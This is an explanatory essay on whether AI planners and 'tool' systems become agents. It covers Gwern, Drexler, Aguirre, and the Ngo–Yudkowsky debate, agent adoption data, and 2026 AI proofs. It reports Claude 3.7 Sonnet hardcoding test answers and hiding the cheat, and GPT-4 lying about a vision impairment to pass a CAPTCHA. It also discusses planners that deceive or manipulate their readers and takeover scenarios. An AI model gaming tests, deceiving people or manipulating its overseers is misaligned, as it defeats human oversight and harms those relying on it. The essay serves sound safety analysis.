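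The loop's tools determine what it can do. With read-only access to the stock list and no email account, it could only draft messages for someone else to send. With a purchasing account, it could spend the £2,000. The hospital can therefore control how much agency the system has by choosing which tools to connect, and it can bring a person back in at the steps it considers riskiest.

### Which parts of agency can sit in different systems?

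An agent needs a goal, knowledge of its situation, the ability to plan, and some means of acting. A human being has all four, but people often divide them among themselves. A client brings a goal to a consultant, who makes a plan, and an employer who has already decided what to build hires someone to build it. The table shows some ways a hospital could divide them with AI.

| Arrangement | Whose goal? | Who knows the situation? | Who plans? | Who acts? |
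|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager describes a shortage to a chatbot and asks for advice | Manager | Manager | AI | Manager |
| An AI reads the hospital's records and recommends a policy | Hospital | AI | AI | Staff |
| A manager decides what to buy and tells an AI to order it | Manager | Mostly the manager | Manager, with details left to the AI | AI |
| The dressing loop | Manager, in writing | Ordinary software | Oracle | Ordinary software |
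| An AI arranges care for an unconscious patient according to recorded wishes | Patient | AI | AI | AI |

In the dressing loop, no single component has everything an agent needs. The goal is a line of text that the manager could replace without retraining anything. The planner could conceivably have no goals of its own, since people can plan for goals they don't share. For example, a security consultant can work out how a burglar would enter a building without wanting to rob it.

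The table shows only where the designers put each function. If training has given the planner aims of its own, its plans may serve those aims in addition to the manager's written goal, and the division of functions would not reveal this. Dividing the functions also has a drawback, because the planner has only the information the other parts give it. A manager who forgets to mention that one ward is closing on Wednesday will get a plan that assumes the ward stays open. Eric Drexler later based a safety proposal, the "open agency" model, on this kind of division.

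### Why Gwern expected tools to become agents

The loop shows that people can turn an oracle into an agent. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will do this, partly because agents are worth more money and partly because agents will be more intelligent.

The economic argument is that as an AI improves, keeping a person in the loop slows the process by a larger factor. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make it at most 1/*h* times faster. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to plan an order and a nurse takes ten minutes to check it. Removing the nurse would halve the time. If a better AI plans the order in one minute, the check takes ten of the eleven minutes, and removing the nurse would make the process eleven times faster.

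The person acting on the system's answers may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, the human players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they chose among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern adds that users rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver uses directions only to reach the destination, and would rather just be there. In Gwern's view, laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but the pressure to make it will remain.

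The other argument is that a system learns more if it can choose what to look at. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest concentration of a disinfectant that kills a bacterium, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 units. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can try 500, then 250 or 750, halving the range every time. Ten tests are enough to find the answer to within one unit, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A system that learns from randomly chosen concentrations needs on the order of a thousand. Machine-learning researchers call the first approach active learning. In a toy problem like this, it reduces the number of examples needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

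Gwern finds similar gains at every level of machine learning. Networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute, and which examples to train on. AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game had reached. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools, because an agent can always choose to only answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to know when acting is unhelpful.

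The examples support a narrower conclusion than the essay's title suggests. A network that chooses its own training images or decides how long to think has no more power over a hospital than one that does neither. The best question-answering systems may therefore make many decisions about their own learning and thinking while still only displaying answers on a screen. The argument is strongest where the missing knowledge lies outside the computer. A system can't learn from reading alone whether a new dressing prevents infections if nobody has tried it, although people could run the trial on the system's advice.

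A forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes another route, which depends on neither markets nor learning. Someone who asks a tool for the best plan wants one that makes good use of all available resources, including the tool itself. If asked how the hospital can stop running out of dressings, a tool might truthfully answer that the hospital should connect it to the ordering system. It could give this answer without wanting power, because that might be the best plan.

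### Drexler's alternative of many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) disputed the assumption that very capable AI has to be one general agent. He proposed a model he called comprehensive AI services, in which developers build systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating between languages or designing a part, and the collection as a whole has general ability. Some services develop new ones, so a hospital that needs something no existing system does can ask for a new system.

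Agents are one class of product among many in this picture, and Drexler saw no reason why they should drive progress. He argued that AI research is itself a set of tasks that specialised systems can take over one by one, so AI can improve quickly without any system improving itself. Earlier writers had imagined an AI that rewrites its own code and so becomes ever more intelligent. Drexler thought that by the time anyone could build such an agent, the services would already do what people wanted it for. One of his chapters is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

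Drexler also had an answer to the bottleneck argument. He argued that people slow a process down if they take part in every step, but needn't if they only guide or monitor it. In the dressing example, a manager could set the budget on Monday and read the log each evening while the loop runs at full speed. Drexler thought competition gave people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, even where it pushed them to automate the work.

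Drexler warned that AI services could help malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build. A forum comment, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, quotes a later post in which he said he took it for granted that concerns about agents were important.

Gwern and Drexler both thought useful agents would exist, but they disagreed about whether agency makes a system more capable in general and how much control people would hand over to get the benefits.

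### From chatbots to agents

The best-known language models of 2022 to 2024 were chatbots. In 2025 and 2026, the companies that made them turned to agents. In April 2025, OpenAI released Codex, an agent that can inspect files, run commands and create documents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development, the field it was built for. Within OpenAI, nearly everyone uses Codex, and it has largely replaced ChatGPT for work. The study comes from OpenAI, and its staff are not typical customers, but they mostly chose a good agent when they were free to use a good chatbot instead.

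Agents' share of traffic has also grown at OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests to models from many providers. According to its *State of AI 2026* (2026), agents accounted for 19 per cent of the tokens customers sent in December 2025 and 79 per cent in November 2026. OpenRouter identifies agents by scoring each customer's access key on seven signals, including how often the model calls tools and how many seconds pass between responses, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026).

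These shares measure tokens, not people or tasks. An agent processes its earlier work again at every step, and nearly 70 per cent of the tokens in an average agent request are text the model has already processed. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. If the monthly shares hold for those weeks, agent traffic grew about 190-fold and all other traffic, including chat, grew about 12-fold.

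The agents also became able to do longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a 50 per cent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The twelve-hour figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model.

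METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fall short of people on work that depends on judgement and has no checkable answer.

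Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. Most of the essay dates from before 2020, when the best-known language models could barely hold a conversation. Within a few years of the first useful chatbots, both developers and customers had moved towards agents. The longer time horizons also fit the argument from learning. METR's original study attributed them mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use, and a system can practise adapting to mistakes by acting.

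Gwern's view fits less well with how models acquired their general knowledge. They got most of it by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing what to train on. Gwern answers that people wrote the text, and that imitating agents is a way of learning to be one. Gwern may be right, but this answer means giving up the claim that a system must choose its own data to become broadly capable.

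Drexler was also only partly right. He expected many specialised systems to cover the range of work between them, but the same few general models now write code, draft contracts and search the scientific literature. Codex spread from programmers to lawyers without anyone developing a separate legal service. Still, most people use agents much as Drexler thought they would use services. They hand over a task with a definite end, look at the result and decide what to do next. Johnston and colleagues found that more than a tenth of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week, with the user deciding what each one is for.

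It isn't clear whether people still make the strategic decisions because they prefer to, as Drexler expected, or because the models aren't yet good enough at judgement. Drexler's explanation will look more likely if people still make those decisions once models match their judgement. Meanwhile, people are giving models bigger tasks. The share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

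### Could developers decide to build only tools?

Governments sometimes forbid things that markets favour. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, that they should prohibit AI systems that are at once highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable. He calls all other AI systems "Tool AI". This is broader than the usual meaning because it includes some systems that act, such as an auction bot, which is autonomous but narrow. A very capable oracle also qualifies, because it is general but passive. Systems with two of the three properties would be legal but would need careful management.

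Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions themselves. Where a system does act alone, he wants its developers to guarantee limits on what it can do by estimating the probability of failure and justifying the estimate. Engineers already produce such estimates for other safety-critical equipment. For software, the justification might be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. Programmers can prove such things for short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do it for much larger ones.

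He thinks society would lose less by waiting to build general agents than most people expect. The world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, and AI tools can make them much more productive without replacing them. He accepts that some cures would come later and calls this a real loss. But society can still build general agents once it knows how to make them safe, and it may not get a second chance if it rushes. He answers "a clear…maybe" to whether people can manage the problems that tools would bring, including fraud, lost jobs and personalised manipulation.

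In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that engineers can't make AIs into "docile tools" just by wishing for it. Developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training AIs to be effective on harder and harder problems will make them more driven and more like agents, whatever anyone intended.

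One of their examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025. When it had to write code that passed certain tests, it sometimes wrote code that just returned the expected answers, and users reported that it hid this by putting the cheating code in other files. Neither Anthropic nor the users wanted that. Another example is an early test of GPT-4, in which the model had to get past a puzzle designed to keep out bots and told a human worker that it had a vision impairment and needed help.

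These cases are good evidence that developers don't fully control what training produces, but weaker evidence that a system trained only to answer would become an agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated mostly in coding environments where it could edit files and run tests, and GPT-4 was working on a task that required it to interact with the outside world. People had already made both systems at least partly agents. Yudkowsky and Soares add that companies are building agents deliberately because customers and investors want them. That is a strong reason to expect agents, but it counts against Aguirre only if no law could change what the companies do.

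The dressing loop is a more practical difficulty for his plan, because a customer who buys a model that only answers can turn it into an agent with a few lines of code. A company that runs the model on its own computers can watch for this, much as OpenRouter does when it measures how quickly questions arrive, but nobody can once the company has published the model for anyone to download. Aguirre's essay calls for strong restrictions on the public release of powerful models, mainly because users can strip out the safeguards, and a rule that kept general models as tools would need the same restrictions.

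## If people carry out the plan, is a powerful planner still dangerous?

Suppose a hospital never connects its AI planner to anything. It prints a plan, the managers read it, and the staff carry it out. In their 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether an arrangement like this would make a very capable planner safe. Ngo proposed a system that only writes plans for people to read. Yudkowsky replied that this makes little difference, because the danger comes from a strong search for plans that work, whoever carries them out.

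### The argument that planning is itself the danger

Yudkowsky asked people who summarise the conversation not to present any one point as his main idea. His replies on this subject fit together roughly as follows:

1. Some goals are so hard to reach that almost no sequence of actions leads to them.
2. A plan that reaches such a goal must come from a process that picks out, from a huge number of possible plans, the few that lead there.
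3. People who carry out a plan are one more link in the chain of causes between the system's output and the goal.
4. A process that picks plans by where they lead has no built-in division between steps that solve the problem and steps that mislead or harm people.
5. For many goals, plans that deceive or disable people reach the goal more reliably than plans that leave people in charge.
6. So a strong enough search for plans that work is dangerous by default, whoever carries the plans out.

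The claim is about what happens by default. Yudkowsky accepted that someone who knew enough could build a planner without this problem, but he didn't expect anyone to learn how before dangerous systems arrived.

He used "search" to mean any process that chooses outputs because of where they lead, however it works inside. To stop people thinking about minds, he had sometimes asked them to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. (Maximising paperclips is the field's stock example of a harmless-sounding goal.) The time machine has no beliefs or desires, but it would still emit instructions that kill its operators if killing them led to more paperclips. So even if Karnofsky is right that a tool doesn't "want" anything, the tool could still print a lethal plan.

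To illustrate people carrying out an AI's plan, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that designs molecular machines and outputs strings of DNA. He saw no obvious difference in safety between a system that sends the strings straight to a protein laboratory and one whose operators read them off a screen and retype them into an email. The example is convincing because the operators can't tell what the DNA would do, whereas a manager who reads a new cleaning rota can understand it and might reject it. Having people carry out a plan adds no safety by itself, but the example doesn't show how much safety their judgement adds.

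Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, described in his notes on it a start-up plan that would bring wealth and acclaim to virtually anyone who followed it. To work so reliably, the plan would have to cover whatever might go wrong, perhaps with methods for finding and exploiting competitors' psychological weak points. Soares thought such a plan would be frightening even if no goal-directed system had written it. He added that people who keep going back to an AI for revised instructions are also following a plan in this sense.

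Soares thought such a plan would be especially hard to stop. Suppose a hospital's plan keeps infections falling even when suppliers fail, wards resist and the budget shrinks. A director who cancels it halfway is one more obstacle to lower infections. People want the plan to overcome every obstacle except that one, and Soares thought this was unnatural to ask for. Human executors help because they can stop work. They lose that advantage if an early step commits them to continuing, such as signing a ten-year contract in the first week.

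### Three ways to select a plan

Ngo pointed out that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognises objects, doesn't choose what to recognise for the sake of the results. He asked why a planner couldn't be indifferent to the results of the plans it produces. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for "nonwet water", because a plan just is a path to an outcome.

Ngo and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different things. In a later summary, Ngo distinguished an AI that works out the best plan for a given scenario from an AI that chooses what to say to achieve its goals. Both reason about consequences, but only the second reasons about the consequences of its own answer. Ngo also expected Yudkowsky to object that feedback from people would teach a planner to produce plans that get good feedback, whether or not the plans are good. So a planner might select a plan because it would achieve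 the goal if people followed it, because people would approve of it, or because showing it to people would itself achieve the goal.

These rules can lead to very different plans. Suppose a hospital has 40 infections a month and its planner is considering four documents. The numbers in the table are invented. The last column assumes that staff follow a plan if they approve it and otherwise change nothing, except that the false warning frightens them into stricter hygiene whether or not they approve the plan.

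| Document | Monthly infections if staff follow it | Chance that staff approve it | Expected monthly infections once staff have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove catheters a day earlier | 10 | 60% | 22 |
| Close both wards and rebuild them | 4 | 5% | 38 |
| Put up posters about hand-washing | 36 | 95% | 36 |
| Hold weekly inspections, with a false warning that police are investigating the wards | 30 | 20% | 12 |

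A planner that chooses the plan with the best results if followed will print the plan to rebuild the wards. One that chooses the plan that will win the most approval will print the posters, and one that chooses the document that will have the best effect when shown will print the false warning. The managers probably hoped for the advice about catheters, but none of these planners will print it.

The rules also create different dangers for the reader. If a planner scores plans only by what would happen if people followed them, misleading the reader doesn't improve a plan's score, though the plan may still harm the reader or deceive someone else. If the planner selects plans for approval, making a plan look good does improve its score. If it selects documents for the effect of showing them, it uses the reader to produce that effect, and the documents don't have to be plans.

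Writers on AI safety forums have grouped designs under the name "decoupled" AI, meaning that the system doesn't simply take whichever action scores best on its goal. One is essentially Karnofsky's tool, which only prints its output. Another works out which action people would approve if they heard it described, then carries out that action itself. How a system selects plans is therefore a separate decision from who carries them out, and having people carry them out settles only the second.

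People on the same forums have argued over whether a planner would evaluate the effects of its own output. One side holds that printing a plan is an action like any other, so a superintelligent planner that can only print will print whatever gets the best results from its readers. The other side replies that a program can search a huge number of plans without calculating how its printout will affect anyone. For example, suppose someone asks a planner, for fun, how to make as many paperclips as possible. If the program scores each plan by how many paperclips it would yield when carried out, the score doesn't account for how the answer affects the person reading it.

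Defenders of the first view accepted this for a brand-new planner but didn't think it would last, because people who notice that a plan manipulates them will correct the planner, and every correction moves it towards selecting what people accept. Whether training on approval must have this effect depends on the training method. If a programmer wrote the planner's scoring rule by hand, anyone can settle the dispute by reading the code. A trained network has no written scoring rule to check, and one that looks for the best plan and prints it might behave, on every training example, exactly like one that looks for whatever makes the operator believe they are reading the best plan.

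### Planning for situations that aren't real

Ngo then proposed a planner that takes a hypothetical situation and a goal, and returns a plan for reaching the goal from there. The hospital might describe an imaginary hospital with different wards, staff and suppliers, and ask how that hospital could cut its infections. Ngo thought such a planner differed from an agent that tries to achieve goals in its own situation, even though the planner's plans would work if someone used them in the situation described.

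Yudkowsky conceded more on this point than on any other in the discussion of planning. He called the idea coherent and said that a planner that really considered only hypothetical situations would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", because it would not be optimising the actual world. But he had several reservations.

One reservation was that developers might reward a system only for plans about imaginary situations and still not get one concerned only with imaginary situations. Yudkowsky compared this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes without producing humans who explicitly aim to pass on as many genes as possible. Another was that a plan that would kill or mentally corrupt its operators in the imaginary situation might do the same to the real operators who read it. For example, a persuasive speech written for an imaginary hospital director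 might work just as well on a real one.

He also pointed out that someone could describe the real world to the planner and call it hypothetical. Soares said that some readers would still see a difference, because the planner only describes plans that would work, while an agent executes them. Yudkowsky agreed that this is a difference, but said that the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from being an agent. His point was that the planner hadn't needed any new desire or sense of caring about reality to become dangerous.

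A planner is safer if it really treats its readers as outside the problem, because it then has no reason to choose a plan for its effect on them. But people would have to give up some of this protection to get useful plans. Advice for an imaginary hospital helps a real one only as far as the two are alike, and the more alike they are, the more likely a harmful step is to work in the real hospital too.

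A related proposal asks an AI to consider an Earth without advanced AI, find the most probable way a small group of people there cures cancer, and describe what they did. Besides setting the plan on a hypothetical Earth, the proposal has the AI choose the most probable way to succeed instead of the most effective one. The most probable way is likely to be something people might have done anyway, so it probably involves fewer strange and extreme steps. For the same reason, it may be less useful on problems people couldn't have solved by themselves.

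### How much of the search is about people?

Ngo suspected that a plan has a part that cooperates with whoever carries it out and a part that works against them. He accepted that the two aren't different in kind and probably can't be separated, but thought one could be much larger than the other, especially if the system had to keep its description of the plan short and high-level. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion and hoping to keep only the good parts.

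Yudkowsky answered the point about short descriptions with a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" This high-level plan is perfectly safe but useless, because all the work remains to be done. He asked why, if a short plan would save the world, people hadn't already thought of it. Finding a plan that people had missed would require the system to understand many complicated things about the world, and he thought the danger lay in that work. Shortening the description limits how much a planner can tell its readers, but it doesn't weaken the search that produced the plan.

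Ngo then asked whether developers could train a system that spends 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if a system designs molecular machines and spends 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators, it is lethal. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never finishes working out how to kill them.

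Yudkowsky was right that the share of time a planner spends thinking about its operators is a poor measure of safety. A planner might work on chemistry for weeks and then need only a moment to find a way round them. It might also spend half its time thinking about them to explain itself clearly. Ngo later suggested a more useful measure: how much extra reward a system gets in training from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at engineering. If engineering earns more reward at every stage, training would probably not produce a manipulator. Yudkowsky doubted this too, again because skills learned for one task can carry over to others. Humans can build nuclear power plants, for example, although evolution never rewarded them for doing so.

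Yudkowsky and Ngo also had planners of different strengths in mind. Yudkowsky was thinking about what he called a pivotal act, a feat large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He thought this would take engineering skills noticeably beyond any human's. Ngo was thinking about the first systems that can make plans and do research beyond human ability. He pointed out, and Yudkowsky agreed, that existing systems already beat people at many tasks without being general enough even to try to take over the world.

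AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is not dangerous in the way Ngo and Yudkowsky were discussing. Ngo asked how designing a molecular machine differs from predicting how a protein folds, and Yudkowsky said the question seemed important to him. If the two tasks needed the same kinds of thinking, he said, people could maybe use a successor to AlphaFold 2 for the design work and be just as safe. He didn't believe they did, but he thought one of the more plausible miracles would be a specialised designer that never learns enough to notice the humans around it. So his argument applies to a planner only if its task requires general reasoning about the world.

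### Do most plans for curing cancer harm people?

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is a dialogue that the forum writer Raemon based on a real conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It tries to explain Yudkowsky's point by removing the AI almost completely. Wentworth's character imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He expects most of the promising ones to involve acquiring resources, a standard instrumental subgoal. He also expects most ways of acquiring resources to be bad for people, because a plan can gain resources without meeting any of the many conditions needed to respect everything people value.

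Raemon's character suggests that researchers could inspect the plans and reject the harmful ones, but adds that they may not be able to tell which plans are harmful and may have to read a vast number before reaching a good one. Wentworth's character thinks people imagine asking an oracle for 100 plans and finding about half reasonable, when the true proportion is far smaller.

Ngo objected in the comments that the argument proves too much. He replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks ranging from beating a grandmaster at chess to taking over the galaxy, with solving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company in between. The argument's wording fits all of them, but chess programs beat grandmasters without taking control of anything. So the argument needs another premise about which tasks are hard enough to be dangerous, and the dialogue doesn't provide one.

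Several commenters tried to supply it. One suggested that danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it is tied to the outside world. A chess program is safe because it can only consider chess moves. Another imagined an oracle that could consider anything. It advised its user, who was playing a grandmaster, to open by asking him about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster would realise that his opponent knew about an affair, and would lose as gracefully as he could. Ngo accepted that a highly agentic system would do most tasks better, but he was asking how agentic the first system able to do a given task would have to be.

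The danger also depends on the form of the AI's answer. Suppose an AI asked to cure cancer can only specify a chemical mixture for doctors to inject. A mixture of microscopic robots that seize power and use it to research a cure would technically be a solution, but it would be far more complicated than a drug. One commenter pointed out that a more likely failure is a mixture that kills both the cancer and the patient. If the AI instead writes a program to run on a server, the program has to gain some influence over people before it can treat anyone, and gaining harmful influence is then a much smaller step. A hospital can therefore reduce the danger by asking only for a mixture when that is enough.

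Soares raised a difficulty about length. The world is too unpredictable for anyone to write out a complete plan for a hard goal in advance. Even for chess, a list of replies to every possible move would be impossibly long. He thought an oracle with a hard enough goal could do one of four things:

- report that it found no plan
- run out of time or memory
- recommend running another AI that makes decisions as events unfold
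- request constant observations and return one small step at a time, which people would usually be unable to understand

An oracle that finds no plan, or runs out of time, is useless. If it recommends building another AI, that AI needs to be safe. If it gives one step at a time, it is running the project with people relaying its instructions, like the oracle in the loop that ordered wound dressings. Soares acknowledged that curing cancer might be easier than this and might be possible through very fast trial and error.

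### How much depends on the share of harmful plans?

Some commenters disagreed about whether the rarity of good plans matters. One said that rarity alone isn't a great obstacle. Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, so finding a one-in-a-hundred plan takes about 7 bits, and a one-in-ten-billion plan takes only about 33. Researchers could train a model to imitate the reviewers and use it to steer the search. Another commenter answered that if a review takes ten hours and one plan in a hundred million is good, reviewers would need about 100,000 years to find the first example to learn from. The reply was that reviewers can still say which of two bad plans is better. Researchers have taught an AI to do a backflip this way, by having people compare its failed attempts.

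Reviewers' mistakes are a more serious problem than rarity. Suppose an oracle produces 1,000 plans for curing a disease, and 20 of them would succeed. Of those 20, 18 do serious hidden harm and 2 are sound. Assume for simplicity that reviewers discard all 980 plans that would fail and never reject a sound one. If they catch two thirds of the harmful plans, they miss 6, so 6 of the 8 plans that survive the review, or 75 per cent, are harmful. If they catch 95 per cent, they miss 0.9 harmful plans on average, so harmful plans make up 0.9 out of 2.9, or about 31 per cent.

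Let *s* be the share of successful plans that do hidden harm, and *c* the fraction of those harmful plans that reviewers catch. The share of harmful plans among the plans that pass review is then *s*(1 − *c*) / [*s*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *s*)].

| Share of successful plans with hidden harm | Harmful survivors if reviewers catch two thirds | Harmful survivors if reviewers catch 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.6% |
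| 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 90% | 75% | 31% |
| 99% | 97% | 83% |

The formula has no term for who carries out the plan. If the hospital picks one of the eight plans that passed review at random, the chance that it is harmful is 75 per cent whether nurses or robots do the work. Nurses may notice partway through that something is wrong, but then they are acting as a second set of reviewers. If the hospital tries all eight plans and the nurses stop half of the six harmful ones, three of the five completed plans, or 60 per cent, are still harmful. To bring the share below 1 per cent in this example, the reviewers and nurses together would have to catch about 99.9 per cent of the harmful plans. Experiments can measure how well people review AI advice in practice.

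Repeated checks help most when they miss different things. Three independent reviewers who each catch two thirds of the harmful plans would together catch about 96 per cent. If all three overlook the same kind of harm, they catch no more than one reviewer would. One commenter expected this weakness to get worse on complicated problems, because the number of different checks needed probably grows faster than the problem does.

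Most of the argument depends on the assumption that 90 per cent of plans are harmful. With the weaker reviewers, three quarters of the surviving plans are harmful if the share is 90 per cent, but only about one in 28 if it is 10 per cent. Wentworth's character arrived at a high share by considering all possible plans. But no planner draws evenly from all possible plans, and another commenter noted that with infinitely many of them, "most" has no meaning until someone specifies how much weight each plan gets. A language model gives most weight to plans that resemble the ones people write, and very few of the treatment plans doctors have written involve any kind of takeover.

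Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against a planner that has moved away from imitation. The harder developers select for success, the more the planner will produce the plans that succeed most reliably instead of typical ones, and more of those plans may gain power or remove people's ability to interfere. The share of successful plans that do harm therefore probably depends on the planner, the task and how hard the developers have pushed for results. Neither Wentworth nor his critics measured it. Researchers could start by choosing problems whose hidden harms experts already know, having increasingly capable models write plans for them, and counting how many of the successful plans do harm. A steady rise in that share with capability would support Yudkowsky, while a share that stayed low would suggest that Ngo was right about at least the early systems beyond human level.

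### What the AI proofs of 2026 show

Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing when they discussed mathematics. Yudkowsky said that if a computer-readable proof of one very hard theorem would save the world, trying to produce that proof would be a plausible approach, though it might not work. He imagined "a shallow mind" that had memorised a huge number of proof patterns by playing against itself, with a separate program directing the search. Ngo imagined a system that understands mathematics more deeply than people do, and perhaps understands nothing else.

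AI has since produced such proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. That is probably more Lean than humans have written in total.

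General models produced these results, not systems built only to prove theorems. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in which an unreleased research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a known result about it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* says that system is a large language model. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that in July 2026 Alpöge refuted the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebraic geometry, with Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public a few weeks earlier. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a public model from OpenAI, proved the 50-year-old Cycle Double Cover Conjecture in under an hour, though it had been told to spend at least eight.

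Nobody, then, has tested the mathematics-only AI that either man described. Developers trained these models on text about all kinds of subjects, and trained many of them to write software and act as agents, so we can't tell from their proofs whether mathematical training alone would have led to other abilities. The models have proved theorems that no human mathematician had been able to prove, and they haven't taken over the world, but both men had said this was possible. Yudkowsky expected theorem-proving to turn into dangerous general ability more slowly than most other skills.

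The order in which AI has gained abilities fits Ngo's view somewhat better. In the comments on Raemon's dialogue, he imagined watching evolution and wondering whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans took over without solving it, because evolution had shaped their intelligence more for building civilisations than for mathematics. Ngo hoped that AI would instead be good at science well before it was good at seizing power. AI has now solved the Riemann hypothesis, while the best agents still do worse than people at work that requires judgement.

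The proofs fit less well with another part of the optimistic case. In 2021, Soares agreed with Yudkowsky that the AI of the time relied on shallow patterns, and he thought this kind of AI would neither save the world nor destroy it. He expected the real danger to begin with systems that plan more deeply. Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed testing for shallowness by giving a system a problem slightly outside its training examples and watching it fail. A problem that had been open since 1859 is far outside a model's training examples. Either current models have learned something deeper than Soares saw in 2021, or shallow patterns can do much more than he expected.

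Proofs also differ from plans in how people check them. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four computer checks of the whole proof, including one by a second, independently written checking program, found no errors. Rubinstein also explains why the theorems stated in Lean match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, since a computer can confirm a proof without confirming that it proves the intended statement.

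People are still well short of understanding the proof. Rubinstein's guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still rests on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in an interview for *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) that he didn't understand the proof yet but that the computer was far pickier than he was. In terms of the worked example, Lean catches practically every bad proof, whatever process wrote it and whatever that process was selecting for.

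No such program exists for a plan to cure cancer or run a hospital. To write one, people would have to state precisely everything they want the plan to protect, and model every part of the world that the plan might affect. In 2021, Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky thought science was harder to do safely than theorem-proving partly because people have to understand and judge the results. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor. He placed an AI that analyses measurements from a particle collider it neither built nor ran between theorem-proving and active science, and thought it might be less dangerous than one that designs its own experiments.

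Williams asks whether the proof is an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. It is good evidence that a general model can carry out a very powerful search, but little evidence about what such a search would find if someone asked for a plan, because a program, Lean, checks the mathematics. If the same kind of model wrote a plan for a hospital, the managers would have to find any hidden harm themselves.

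## How well do people check what an AI tells them to do?

Staff who carry out an AI's plans protect a hospital from a bad plan only if they notice that it is bad and refuse to carry it out. A nurse who notices a dangerous dose might give it anyway, because the ward is busy and the AI is usually right. Researchers have measured how well people do at both noticing and refusing, mostly in 2025 and 2026.

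### Noticing wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people both overlook problems that a system fails to flag and act on its wrong advice. Most of the recent experiments measure the second error.

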